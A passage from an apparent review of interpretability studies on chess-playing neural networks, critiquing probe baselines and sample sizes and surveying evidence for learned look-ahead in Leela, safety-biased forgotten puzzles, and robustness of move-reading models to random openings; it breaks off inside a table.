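| Advancing f/g/h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 77.2% | 70.4% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
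| Advancing a/b/c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 72.9% | 63.3% |
| Centre control | 77.2% | 72.9% | 70.6% | 69.2% |

The small neural network did worse, with 57–67% on standard chess.

The concept vector's lead over logistic regression may come from a difference in scoring. The concept-vector method compares pairs and has no threshold for judging a single position, so its accuracy is probably the share of pairs it orders correctly, which is easier than classifying single positions. If the probe's outputs for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, a probe that orders 83.6% of pairs correctly would classify only about 76% of single positions correctly.

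Accuracy also fell with depth, from roughly 70–85% in layers 2 and 5 to 50–65% at layer 15, where guessing would presumably give 50%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that early layers represent chess much as people do, while deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations. They see a conflict between playing well and representing chess in human terms.

The evidence doesn't support the part about playing strength. Layers 2 and 15 belong to the same network, so a difference between them can't show that stronger networks have fewer human concepts. Running the same probes on the 9M, 136M and 270M models, which differ in strength, would be a more direct test.

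### What a probe can get from the board alone

Lomasov and colleagues report no probe on the raw board and none on an untrained network. Without these baselines, a score of 80% in an early layer is hard to interpret, because the network receives the whole position as input. They describe the early layers as close to the raw board encoding and treat this as a reason why those layers have human-like representations. The closeness could also mean that the probes were reading the position itself.

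A raw-board baseline would use a *bitboard*, a list of zeros and ones with one entry for each combination of piece type, colour and square. A linear probe on this list adds up a weight for every piece on the board. It could identify knight outposts well by giving high weights to knights on advanced central squares, without accounting for whether a pawn protects them.

There is a limit to what it can do, though. A white knight on c5 has pawn support if there is a white pawn on b4, and a knight on e5 has it if there is one on f4. Consider four positions that differ only in these pieces:

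- knight on c5, pawn on b4 (protected)
- knight on e5, pawn on f4 (protected)
- knight on c5, pawn on f4 (unprotected)
- knight on e5, pawn on b4 (unprotected)

The first two positions contain the same pieces in total as the last two, so a linear probe on the raw board must give both pairs the same total score. It therefore can't score both protected knights above a threshold and both unprotected knights below it. If a probe on a later layer can separate all four, the network has combined information about the pieces that is separate in the raw board.

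An untrained network is a useful second baseline because even layers with random weights mix information from different squares, and some of these mixtures happen to help a probe. A third baseline is the random-label control that McGrath and colleagues used on AlphaZero.

Language models that receive a board in their prompt raise the same problem. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation* (2026) examined a model before and after reinforcement learning on a board game with Xs and Os. Before this training, probes could already read simple properties of the prompt, such as whose turn it was, perfectly. They read more complex properties less accurately, and the training did not change that accuracy.

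### The move may give away the theme

The last token raises another problem, because it starts out as the candidate move and several of the six themes sound like descriptions of a move. If the network chooses a2a4 in a position about advancing the a-pawn, the symbol a2a4 strongly suggests the theme. Knight moves are even easier to recognise, since no other piece can make any of the 336 knight moves in the vocabulary.

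The scores fit this explanation. All three probes did worst on centre control and open files, the two themes that depend least on which piece moves. They did better on the four themes that involve a knight or particular pawns. There could be other reasons, such as some themes having clearer labels. A probe that received only the chosen move would show how much of the accuracy comes from the move itself.

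It could also explain the decline with depth. In the early layers, the last token probably still resembles the move's symbol, plus some information from the board. By the final layers, it has to provide an estimate of the winning chances after that move. Two moves with the same estimate can have nearly the same activations there, even if one is a pawn advance and the other a knight move.

Lomasov and colleagues' description of the model obscures this point. They write that it outputs move probabilities, but the action-value network estimates the value of one move at a time. They also give it 18 layers, whereas Ruoss and colleagues give 16. Counting the input embedding and the final output as layers would make up the difference, but they don't explain the number. Layer 15 is either right next to the output or a few layers before it, depending on how they counted.

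The probe that reads all 79 tokens provides some evidence against blaming the last token, because its accuracy also fell with depth. However, it is a weak probe. It gives each token a single weight, then combines the weighted activations:

S(R) = σ(v₂ · ReLU(Rᵀv₁ + b₁) + b₂)

Here R is the table of activations, v₁ holds the 79 token weights, and v₂ holds the weights for the 1,024 combined activations. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and σ turns the result into a probability. The weight for e5 applies to everything the network stores there, so the probe can't easily detect both a knight on e5 and a pawn on f4. The probe has 2,128 adjustable numbers, compared with more than 80,000 for a linear probe with a separate weight for every activation at every token.

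### Too few examples for 1,024 activations

The suite has more themes than the six the researchers used, so if each position has one theme, the average theme has fewer than 250 positions. A linear probe on 1,024 activations can fit any yes/no labels for up to 1,025 positions, unless the positions' activations are arranged in some special way. With a few hundred examples, it could therefore fit the training labels perfectly without finding the concept. The researchers guarded against this by penalising large weights and testing each probe on positions it hadn't trained on.

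These precautions make the accuracy scores more reliable, but they don't make up for the shortage of data. Lomasov and colleagues probably had less than half a position per activation, while McGrath and colleagues had up to about six. A probe with few examples finds a concept more easily when it causes large differences in the activations. If the deeper layers still contained the concept but other quantities varied much more, the probe's accuracy would fall.

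The labels may also limit accuracy. Experts assigned each position to a theme, but a position about centre control can also contain a knight outpost. If positions from other themes served as negative examples, some of the probes' apparent errors were correct answers.

### Why the probes did worse on Chess960

Lomasov and colleagues also collected 240 positions from high-level Chess960 games, 40 for each theme, and experts rated above 2200 labelled them. Memorised openings are much less useful in Chess960, but themes such as centre control remain the same. The researchers therefore take the lower accuracy on these positions as evidence that the network relies on memorised patterns.

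The reported drop is 10–20%, but across the six themes and three probes it ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and averages 7.6. Even as a proportion of the original accuracy, the largest drop is about 15%.

All 18 comparisons show a drop, so the effect is probably real, although the comparisons aren't independent because they share the same 240 positions. The cause is less clear because the new positions came from different games and presumably from different annotators. A probe that had learned quirks of the original collection would do worse on them even if the network represented the themes perfectly. A test on 240 new positions from standard chess, labelled by the same experts, could have checked for this.

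Training the probes only on Chess960 positions didn't settle the question. Compared with training on standard chess, logistic regression did worse on all six themes and the small neural network did better on all six. Lomasov and colleagues suggest that Chess960 positions are harder for the transformer to parse. A simpler explanation for the poor logistic regression scores is that, with 40 positions per theme and five-fold cross-validation, each probe trained on only about 32 examples of its theme. If the test used 80 positions in total per theme, each accuracy would also have a standard error of about five points.

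The 270M model also plays Chess960 much worse than standard chess, but that doesn't necessarily mean it lacks chess concepts. It might recognise a knight outpost and still misjudge its value in an unfamiliar position.

### Absolute pins, with baselines

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, a 2026 study of the same 270M model, examines a concept with an exact definition, the absolute pin. A piece is *absolutely pinned* if it stands between its own king and an enemy bishop, rook or queen, and moving it off that line would illegally expose the king to check. A short program can find the pins in any position, so this concept doesn't require expert labels.

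Pins matter for the model's training target because the network has to work out what the opponent can do next. If a black knight protects a pawn but is pinned to its king, White may be able to take the pawn with the queen, because the knight can't recapture. The network never has to learn that its own pinned pieces can't leave the line of the pin, because its training data contain only legal moves.

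A linear probe identified pins much better than all three baselines: the bitboard, an untrained model and random labels. A pin, like a protected knight, depends on a combination of pieces, so a linear probe on the bitboard can't capture the general rule. The pin result is therefore much stronger evidence than the theme scores are that the network computes something beyond its input.

This is evidence only about what the activations contain. To test whether the network uses the information, the researchers shifted the activations along the pin direction, using the average difference in activations between positions with and without pins. The network's estimated winning chances changed, which seemed to be good evidence that it uses its representation of pins, but two further checks weakened that evidence.

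In the first check, the researchers measured how often the recommended move changed. This was rare, even though the most probable value bin changed much more often. The difference makes sense, because each bin covers only 0.78 percentage points and the network evaluates every legal move separately. Suppose its best move has an estimated value of 59% and the next best has 55%. If an edit lowers both by three points, each estimate moves by about four bins, but the recommendation stays the same. In general, an edit that changes the values of moves a₁ and a₂ by δ₁ and δ₂ makes the network switch from a₁ to a₂ only if

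δ₂ − δ₁ > Q̂(s, a₁) − Q̂(s, a₂)

An edit can therefore have a large effect on the network's view of the position and almost none on its play.

### A larger effect from a different concept

The second check used a *placebo*, a direction for the broader concept of a king and an enemy bishop, rook or queen being on the same line, regardless of what stands between them. Shifting the activations in this direction had a larger effect than shifting them by the same amount in the pin direction.

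The two directions were nearly orthogonal, so the placebo's effect can't come from containing much of the pin direction. Two random directions among 1,024 activations are also usually nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of around 1/√1024 ≈ 0.03 in size. But the small overlap is surprising here, because every absolute pin requires a king and an enemy piece on the same line. Possibly many of the unpinned positions also contained such a line, in which case comparing pinned and unpinned positions would have removed most of what the concepts share.

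The placebo result shows that a change in the output isn't specific evidence that the network uses pins, because other meaningful directions can change the output more. It doesn't prove that the network ignores pins. A random direction is a weaker control than a placebo because most random directions have little effect on the network.

Karvonen's piece-deletion test on move-reading models avoids part of this problem, because he knew in advance which moves the edit should make legal. A similar test for pins would check whether the edit raises the value of captures that the pinned piece could have answered if it weren't pinned, without changing the values of other moves.

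Researchers had a similar setback with Maia-3. They had concluded that one of its attention heads detects knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. The forum post *fork around and find out part 3 interpreting the knight* reports that their earlier causal evidence was misleading. With more carefully designed probes, they found that the head mainly suppresses pointless knight moves.

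### The most readable layer is not always the most important

In both the 270M and 9M models, the pin probe was most accurate at a different layer from the one where patching had the largest effect. Davis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in move-reading models, where probes were most accurate in layers after those where edits worked best. Karvonen's smaller network, which also reads moves, had a one-layer gap in the same direction.

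The evidence that early layers are more human-like is limited because Lomasov and colleagues measured only where a probe could detect a theme, at four depths. The network could use the theme at another layer, or could have extracted it from the board tokens long before layer 15 and already included it in the estimated value.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) examined how Maia-3 handles knight forks at different rating settings. As the rating setting increased, the greatest causal effect shifted to deeper layers, although the network's weights stayed the same.

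A different measurement of Leela's layers gives little support for a general drift away from human concepts. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* measured how strongly the moves each layer would choose favoured the concepts in Stockfish's evaluation. These preferences changed a lot up to layer 5, then stayed stable from layer 6 to layer 10. This shows that a strong transformer can keep these preferences through its middle layers, but the result may not hold for the ChessBench model, which had a different teacher and a different input.

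### How far the comparison with AlphaZero goes

The AlphaZero study and the study of strategic themes differ in almost every part of the method:

| | AlphaZero (McGrath and colleagues) | 270M ChessBench model (Lomasov and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Training target | Search's move distribution and game result | Stockfish's value for one move |
| Concepts | 209 functions written as code | Six themes labelled by experts |
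| Positions per probe | Up to 100,000 | Probably a few hundred |
| Activations the probe reads | All 64 squares | One token, or a restricted combination of all 79 |
| Controls | Raw input, random targets | None reported |
| Change with depth | Many concepts rise, some peak early and then fall | All six themes fall |

The accuracy scores use different scales too. On the AlphaZero study's scale, where guessing scores 0, 85% accuracy becomes 0.70, and 50–65% becomes 0 to 0.30.

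In AlphaZero, as in the ChessBench model, probe accuracy fell in the later layers for some concepts. It fell for Stockfish's threats and material scores but rose for its total score. The six themes are more like components of an evaluation than the evaluation itself, so their decline may be the same effect. We would most expect a rise in the ChessBench model for Stockfish's total score, since the network learned to predict Stockfish's evaluations, but nobody has published a probe for it.

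Some of the difference could come from the architecture. AlphaZero's output layers read all 64 squares, so each square can keep its own information until the end. The ChessBench model produces its estimate from the last layer's output at one token and doesn't use the outputs at the other 78. Two of the three theme probes read only that token.

The training target could matter too. AlphaZero outputs probabilities for every move in a single pass, so information about the whole board remains useful late in the network, whereas the ChessBench model needs only the value of one move. This may also explain why steering looks more effective in Leela, which outputs all its move probabilities at once. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reports that strengthening or weakening tactical features in Leela changes the move probabilities almost linearly. A comparable edit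 in the ChessBench model can shift every move's estimate together and leave the choice of move unchanged.

Ruoss and colleagues released ChessBench's data and code, which provide most of what is needed to separate these explanations. Researchers could compute the concepts coded for the AlphaZero study on ChessBench positions and train the same probes on 9M-parameter networks for each of the three targets, reading the 64 square tokens instead of the last token. Differences between the networks would then come mainly from the target, and the raw-board and untrained baselines would show how much of each probe's score depends on what the network learned to compute.

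## Do board-reading networks work out future moves internally?

A probe for pins or king safety looks for facts about the current position. An engine also calculates future moves. A network that plays well without search might do something similar within its layers, or it might only recognise patterns that usually go with good moves. AlphaZero's network appeared to look at least one move ahead, but the evidence for this came only from probes.

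The most detailed evidence is about Leela. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela's network represents the best move two turns later and that, in some positions, its choice of the current move depends on that representation. They studied the network's policy output alone, without Leela's tree search.

### Why separate squares help

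The Leela network in the study is a square-token network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. After each layer, it has 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. To score a move, the policy output combines the numbers on only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on.

Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores information about later moves on the squares the pieces move to. Their running example is a puzzle in which White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. They count each side's turn separately, so these are the first, second and third moves. If the network relies on the rook move when it chooses the knight move, disturbing the activations on h4 should make it less likely to play the knight to g6.

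Activation patching can test whether a board-reading network works out future moves internally, one square and one layer at a time, which takes 960 experiments per puzzle. AlphaZero's convolutional network also has separate numbers for each square, but it spreads information only between neighbouring squares. In a transformer, each attention head has one weight for every pair of squares, so a researcher can also cut a single connection, such as the one between h4 and g6, and leave everything else in place.

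### Hard puzzles and small changes

Look-ahead is easiest to detect in positions that need it. Jenner and colleagues filtered 900,000 Lichess puzzles, using a small convolutional network with 390,000 parameters to remove the easy ones. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave each of the player's moves in the winning line a probability of at least 50% and the small network gave each 10% or less. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was nearly forced. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) passed.

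Patching also needs a second version of each position, in which the original best move is no longer good. A program made a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square. It kept those that lowered Leela's probability for the original best move to below 10% but hardly changed the tiny network's estimate for that move. From these, it chose the one that changed the tiny network's move probabilities least.

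This filter rules out crude changes, such as a new black pawn that attacks g6, because the tiny network would react to them too. In the knight example, a suitable change might let a black piece guard h4, which would not affect the knight's first move but would prevent the checkmate two turns later.

### The square of a move nobody has played

Jenner and colleagues patched activations from the altered position into the original one and measured the change in the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)).

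Patching the third move's landing square at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers excluded that square, the altered square and the first move's landing square, then took the largest effect among the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle. These maxima averaged only 0.55, even though taking the largest effect raises the comparison figure.

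The square that mattered most changed across the layers. In the early layers it was the altered square, because nothing else in the input differed. In the middle layers it was h4, where the third move lands, and in the last layers it was g6, where the first move lands and where the policy output gets its answer. So information the network needs to choose its move is on h4 in the middle layers and later moves to g6.

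The squares of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. The researchers suggest this is because the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, or because suppressing it doesn't make the first move look worse. They don't know why the network stores moves on landing squares rather than starting squares.

The filter also raised the share of puzzles in which the first two moves land on the same square, as when the opponent captures a sacrificed piece, from 47% to 83%. The effects were much weaker in the other 17% of the filtered puzzles, so the evidence is strongest for sacrifices.

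### How the information gets back to the first move

To find out how the information travels from h4 to g6, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the network's 360 attention heads. One head in layer 12, L12H12, had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's.

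They then set this single weight to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5. A drop of 1.5 would cut a probability of 50% to 18%. This did far more damage than setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together. But the effect was smaller in most puzzles, so L12H12 is probably one of several routes.

Other heads seem to work in the opposite direction, from a future move to its consequences. The researchers found 22 heads whose weights follow the moves of a knight, 27 that follow a bishop's and 29 that follow a rook's. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could pass on which squares a rook would attack from there.

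To test this, they blocked information from leaving the third move's landing square, but only in the heads for the piece that makes that move. They left the link to the piece's starting square intact so that the network could still represent the move. The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. The same block in heads for other pieces, or on a random square, had little effect, so the drop is unlikely to come simply from disabling part of the network.

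### Reading the third move with a probe

The probe in the study copies the way an attention head compares two squares. Given the first move's landing square t₁, which is known from Leela's own output, it estimates the probability that the third move lands on square y:

P(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y(h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c)

Here h_y holds the activations on square y, U and V are tables of weights that the probe learns, and c is a constant. A second probe of the same form predicts the starting square.

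After layer 12, the probe correctly predicted the third move's landing square on 92% of puzzles it hadn't trained on. The same probe reached 15% on an untrained copy of Leela, so most of its accuracy must come from what Leela learned in training. The 92% applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and whose winning line is nearly forced. In an ordinary position there may be no single third move to predict.

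### Further ahead, and along more than one line

Diogo Cruz continued these experiments on the same network in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. He sorted the puzzles by where the moves land, giving each new square the next number. The knight puzzle is labeled 112 because its first two moves land on the same square and its third lands on another.

He found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Probe accuracy fell for moves further ahead, and for the seventh move it was low but still above that of an untrained network. Patching the fifth move's square had a noticeable effect in most groups of puzzles, but the size of the effect depended on the pattern. It was strong in 11223, where the opponent captures the piece that made the third move and the player then moves elsewhere. It was almost zero in 11233, where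 the fifth move captures the piece the opponent has just moved.

L12H12 responded to the same pattern of an offered piece, a capture and a move to a new square, whether these were moves one to three or three to five. Cruz takes this reuse at different points in a line as a sign of a general mechanism, but the head could equally be a sacrifice detector that works at several depths. L12H12 also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while L12H17, in the same layer, mattered more in longer lines without checkmate. In puzzles of the 123 type, where all three moves land on different squares, patching any single head had little effect.

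Jenner and colleagues had followed only the winning line. To look for a second line, Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave about half its probability to each of two first moves, A and B. Patching the third move's square in line B often raised the probability of A, and patching the third move's square in line A often raised the probability of B. This suggests that the network represents the follow-ups to both moves.

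This doesn't show that the network compares the two lines. The probabilities of all moves add up to 1, so anything that weakens B automatically raises A's probability. The attention weights in L12H12 fit this simpler account, because the head carried information back along each line separately, with no sign of exchange between them. Cruz says that his results can't settle whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

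### Solutions that disappear in the last layer

A network may work out the right line and still play something else. Elias Sandmann and two co-authors studied this in a revised version of *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, using the same Leela network. They fed the activations after each layer straight into the policy output, skipping the remaining layers. This gave them move probabilities at every depth, and they entered each depth in a tournament as a separate player. They number the layers from 0 to 14.

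| Layer that supplies the moves | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input only | 351 |
| 0 | 609 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1082 |
| 12 | 1356 |
| 13 | 1670 |
| 14 (the full network) | 2268 |

Playing strength rises quickly up to layer 5, hardly changes until about layer 10 and then more than doubles. This second rise begins in the layers where the patching experiments found information moving from the third move's square to the first move's square. This fits the idea that look-ahead contributes to playing strength, but other computations finish in the same layers.

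In other puzzles, a middle layer ranked the right move first but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles* and found 8,648 of them, using the same difficulty filters that gave 23,601 solved ones. They also required the full network to find the rest of the winning line when given the first move, which shows that it can follow the idea.

Middle layers play badly, so a correct answer there could be luck, especially since most of the solutions are checks or captures and the early layers favor captures. The researchers therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square mattered in the same layers, and a probe identified the third move up to 79% of the time, against 90% for solved puzzles. Among the forgotten puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the right move still ranked first at layer 13,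 cutting the one weight in L12H12 removed that move from first place in 29.9%. Look-ahead therefore supports many of these answers, although the right move stayed first in most cases.

In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the network still ranked the right move first after the last layer's attention step, so the feed-forward step that follows, which processes each square separately, must have displaced it. In 68.3% of cases the new choice was a quiet move, neither a check nor a capture. Of the lost solutions, 87.3% involved a sacrifice.

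### A preference for safety

To find out what changes between the layers, Sandmann and colleagues used evaluation terms from Stockfish 8, as the AlphaZero study had done. For each layer, they averaged the change in a term c over the legal moves, weighted by the layer's probability π(m) for each move:

Δc = Σₘ π(m) (c(s′) − c(s))

The middle layers favoured moves that threaten the opponent, while the late layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

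They then shifted the activations to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. This shift at layer 13 raised the share of puzzles solved in a general set of 10,000 from 88.6% to 92.4%. They chose the strength of the shift on half the puzzles and measured the result on the other half. Random shifts did much worse. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles in the larger collection.

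This is good evidence that a preference for safe moves makes the network miss solutions. It is less clear that the shift restores the solutions that look-ahead had found, because the shifted network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward aggressive play, so a more aggressive network might do better on all of them. On the general set, the shifted network solved 519 puzzles that the original had failed, but failed 129 that the original had solved.

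The preference for safe play doesn't come directly from the training target. Leela's policy learns from a search's visit counts, and when the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it spent 93.1% of its visits on the right move on average. Had these positions occurred in training, the labels would have favored the right move. The researchers suggest that safe play is a sensible rule in typical training games and that the network also applies it to rare positions where the rule fails.

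Leela's value output rated the position after the right move above the position after the policy's move in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles. This may help explain why Leela plays better when it evaluates every legal move than when it follows its policy, although the value version also has the advantage of looking one move ahead. With enough tree search, Leela also solved forgotten puzzles, but it needed less search when it used the move probabilities from layer 13.

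### Tracing a move through the whole network

Patching and ablation require researchers to choose which squares or heads to examine. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (April 2026), Rui Lin and co-authors tried to break down the entire computation of a newer Leela network, BT4. They trained substitutes for each layer's attention and feed-forward steps. Each substitute has 16,384 features, only 30 of which are active on any square. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "the squares an enemy rook defends".

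For a given move, they removed one feature at a time and measured how the move's probability changed. They kept the most influential features and linked those that strongly affected one another, forming a graph they call a *reasoning pathway*. The substitutes only approximate the network, with an error of up to 30% in size, so a pathway may miss part of the real computation.

One pathway came from a position with the same idea as the knight puzzle above. While BT4 chose the sacrifice on g6, features for a rook attack were active on h4, and a feature in layer 14 carried this information to g6. This agrees with the patching results, which came from a different network and method. However, this is only one position, and the researchers selected it as an illustration.

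In the researchers' main case study, BT4 prefers another move to an immediate checkmate. White can give checkmate by taking on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, and gave 35.8% to a pawn capture on g7. When the researchers removed White's pawn on g2, which has no part in the checkmate, the probability of the queen move rose to 91.7%. Removing only the feature that detects this pawn raised it almost as much, to 90.6%.

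Lin and colleagues think the pawn made White's defence look secure, which favoured a cautious move. This resembles the safety preference in the older Leela network. Such failures are rare in BT4, which solved 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles. Its accuracy fell to 89.0% for mate in three and 70.7% for mate in five.

They also report that BT4 reasons about different moves in parallel. They compared the 100 most influential features for each of the two likeliest moves in a position. The overlap, which is the number of shared features divided by the number in either set, averaged 7.05%, or about 13 shared features. When BT4 strongly preferred one move, the overlap fell to 1.63%, or about three features. Features in one move's set also influenced each other much more than they influenced features in the other move's set.

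Part of this separation follows from the network's design. The policy output scores each move from the squares where it starts and ends, so the late features for different moves have to be on different squares. Lin and colleagues describe the parallel pattern as consistent with this design. The overlap rose to 13.7% when both moves started from the same square. Their measurements show that the network computes support for several moves in parallel, but not that each computation follows a line of play to its end.

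### What each part of attention does in Chessformer

Monroe and colleagues examined the more basic question of how attention finds the relevant squares. In their Chessformer networks, each attention score is the sum of a board-based bias (GAB) and a content-based part. They measured how similar each part stays across 30,000 positions in Maia-3.

| Average correlation of attention scores | Board-based bias | Content-based part |
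|---|---|---|
| Same square, different positions | 0.770 | 0.230 |
| Different squares, same position | 0.005 | 0.816 |

The bias mostly depends on the square, and the content-based part mostly depends on the position. In one example, the bias for White's rook on c1 picks out the squares a rook's move away, while the content-based part picks out the important pieces. Their sum points the rook to a pinned black knight on c5. The bias isn't completely fixed, since in one head of Leela-CF it covered many kinds of movement early in the game and mainly king moves late in the game.

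This suggests how the knight, bishop and rook heads in the older Leela network could work, since that network adds a similar bias to its attention scores. L12H12 seems to work differently. Jenner and colleagues found that the content-based part of its attention scores was enough on its own to identify the third move's landing square, so the head apparently finds that square using information the network has stored there.

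Monroe and colleagues also broke Maia-3's activations into 8,192 features and found many that represent tactics such as forks and pins, with the strongest activations on the squares involved. They could interpret some features only after seeing which squares those features were active on. They call these results preliminary and report no test of look-ahead.

### Look-ahead is not the same as search

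Experiments on Leela show that in some difficult positions the network stores information about a specific later move on the square where the piece will land, and depends on that information to choose the current move. Shallow pattern matching on the current move alone can't easily explain this, because the experiments used altered positions chosen to leave a weaker network's choice of move unchanged.

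A search procedure would do more. It would try several moves, judge the position at the end of each line, compare the results, and calculate further where the outcome is unclear. Jenner and colleagues say they didn't test whether the network compares lines. Nobody has shown that Leela's network judges the position at the end of a line either, or that it uses more layers for harder positions. A single pass always uses the same 15 layers, so any calculation inside it has a fixed limit, whereas a tree search can continue as long as it has time.

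The evidence also comes from a small selection of positions. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and Cruz's results vary so much between patterns that "the network looks seven moves ahead" would be a misleading general description. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes the look-ahead found in Leela, and in a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, as "task-specific and horizon-bound".

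### The same test on other networks

No one appears to have published this test for a move-reading model or for the ChessBench models. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) and *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* both review research on the inner workings of chess networks, and attribute look-ahead to Leela and board tracking to models that read PGN.

Jenner and colleagues thought the largest ChessBench model might also look ahead, because it is about as strong as their Leela network. Small ChessBench networks improved with extra layers, which would fit this idea.

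The test should be feasible there, since 64 of the tokens stand for squares. A researcher could change one piece in the FEN and patch the token for h4. Comparing candidate moves would provide a control, because the patch should lower the value of the knight move to g6 but not the value of moves that don't depend on the rook. The main difficulty is that the network produces its estimate from a single token, so it may store a future move there, or on one of the 13 tokens that don't stand for squares. A weak effect on h4 would then be little evidence that the network doesn't work out future moves.

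Move-reading models are harder to test for lookahead. In Karvonen's networks, the activations at a single character represent the whole board, so replacing them would change the network's representation of every square at once, along with its estimate of the players' strength. Even in a model that reads moves square by square, the token h4 only records that a piece moved from or to h4 at some point, and it may appear several times in a game or not at all.

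Making the altered position is also difficult. A researcher can't add a pawn to a list of moves. They have to replace an earlier move and keep all the later moves legal, and the change then affects the activations at every character that follows. Editing the network's internal board, as Davis and colleagues did when they moved two black pawns, would avoid this, but the researcher would have to assume that the edit affects nothing else.

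A probe for future moves would be easier to train. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* describes one team that could predict GPT-2's output four tokens ahead from the activations in some of its layers, and another that found little such signal in small language models. In chess, a probe like this could score well without any look-ahead, because recaptures and familiar openings make many future moves easy to guess. Ruling this out would take a filter like the one for Leela, which requires a model strong enough to solve puzzles that a tiny network can't, and Karvonen's networks may be too weak for that.

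Allie would be a better candidate because it is stronger. But it learned from human moves and not from a search, so if it showed no look-ahead, either its input or its training target could be the reason. Maia-3 could help separate these explanations, because it reads the board and has the same basic design as Leela-CF but predicts human moves. Running the patching experiments on Maia-3 and Leela-CF would show how much of the look-ahead depends on learning from a search.

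## What happens on positions unlike the training games?

The look-ahead experiments used puzzles from real games, so their positions resembled ones the networks had trained on. Unfamiliar positions are a harder test, and what counts as unfamiliar depends on the input. A strange sequence of moves can cause a move-reading model to make mistakes even if it leads to an ordinary position. A network that reads a single FEN doesn't receive the earlier moves, so only an unusual arrangement of pieces is unfamiliar to it.

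### Twenty random moves before the game

Karvonen had his networks play Stockfish at its weakest level, with 5,000 games from the normal starting position and 5,000 that began with 20 random moves. The table's last column shows the effect of adding his "high skill" direction, which is the activations for strong play minus those for weak play.

| Network and start | Score, unedited | Score, skill direction added |
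|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| 16 layers, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% |
| 8 layers, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% |

Random moves can leave either side with a lost position, which might pull any match towards an even score, but that would not explain why the networks' scores fell far below 50%. Stockfish at level 2 scored the same 81.2% against level 0 from the normal start and after 20 random moves.

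One possible explanation is that the networks fail to track the pieces because such sequences were absent from their training games. Another is that they still track the pieces correctly but predict the moves of a weak player. People who open with random-looking moves are usually beginners, so an accurate network should predict more bad moves after them.

Karvonen's rating probe gives some support to the second explanation. It classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as played by weak players. But the probe was trained on ordinary games and could only classify players as weak or strong, so it had no way to mark a game as unlike anything in its training data.

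Adding the skill direction is a better test. The edit adds the same numbers to the activations in every position, so it contains no information about where the pieces are, and it should not have helped much if the network had simply lost track of them. But it raised the larger network's score from 16.7% to 43.2%. From the normal start, where nothing suggested weak play, the same kind of edit added less than three points.

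The random moves lowered the larger network's Elo from about 144 points above Stockfish level 0 to 279 points below it. The edit recovered 232 of the 423 lost points, so at least that much of the loss seems to come from imitation. The true share could be larger, because the edit is crude and Karvonen did not search its settings exhaustively.

Karvonen's blog post on the experiment, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, leaves the cause of the remaining loss open. The network may generalise poorly to strange games, or a better edit might recover more of its ability. Running the board probe on the games with random openings would help to distinguish between these explanations. The transformer that Walker and Lyons trained only to output the board got 97.4% of positions in random games exactly right, which suggests that a network can keep track of the board despite strange moves, although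 Karvonen's networks never had to output it.

### An opponent that looks for illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity (February 2026) tested whether move-reading models are *sound*, meaning that they never predict an illegal continuation after a legal sequence of moves. An attacker plays White and the model plays Black, always choosing its most probable move. The attacker wins if the model makes an illegal move or wrongly predicts that the game is over.

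The strongest attacker looks one move ahead. For each legal move a, it finds the illegal reply b to which the model M would give the highest probability after the game so far, p, and then plays the move with the highest score:

f(a) = max over illegal b of M(b | p, a)

A variant of this attacker adds up the probabilities of all the illegal replies. Other opponents play random moves, the model's least probable move, or the move the model would play for White.

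Balogh and Jelasity trained models on six datasets. Three contain real or engine games: 16 million Lichess games and 8 million Stockfish games, both prepared by Karvonen, and 500,000 high-quality games from a database. The other three contain 500,000, 2 million and 10 million games of random legal moves. For each dataset, they trained one model to predict the next token and another to spread its probability evenly over all legal continuations. They also trained a version of each with a board probe as an extra target, for 24 models in total.

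The table shows the models trained to predict the next token. The attacker is the variant that adds up the probabilities of illegal moves. Each failure rate comes from 1,000 games that start with ten moves from the training data.

| Training games | Legal moves in unseen games | Games failed against a random opponent | Games failed against the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
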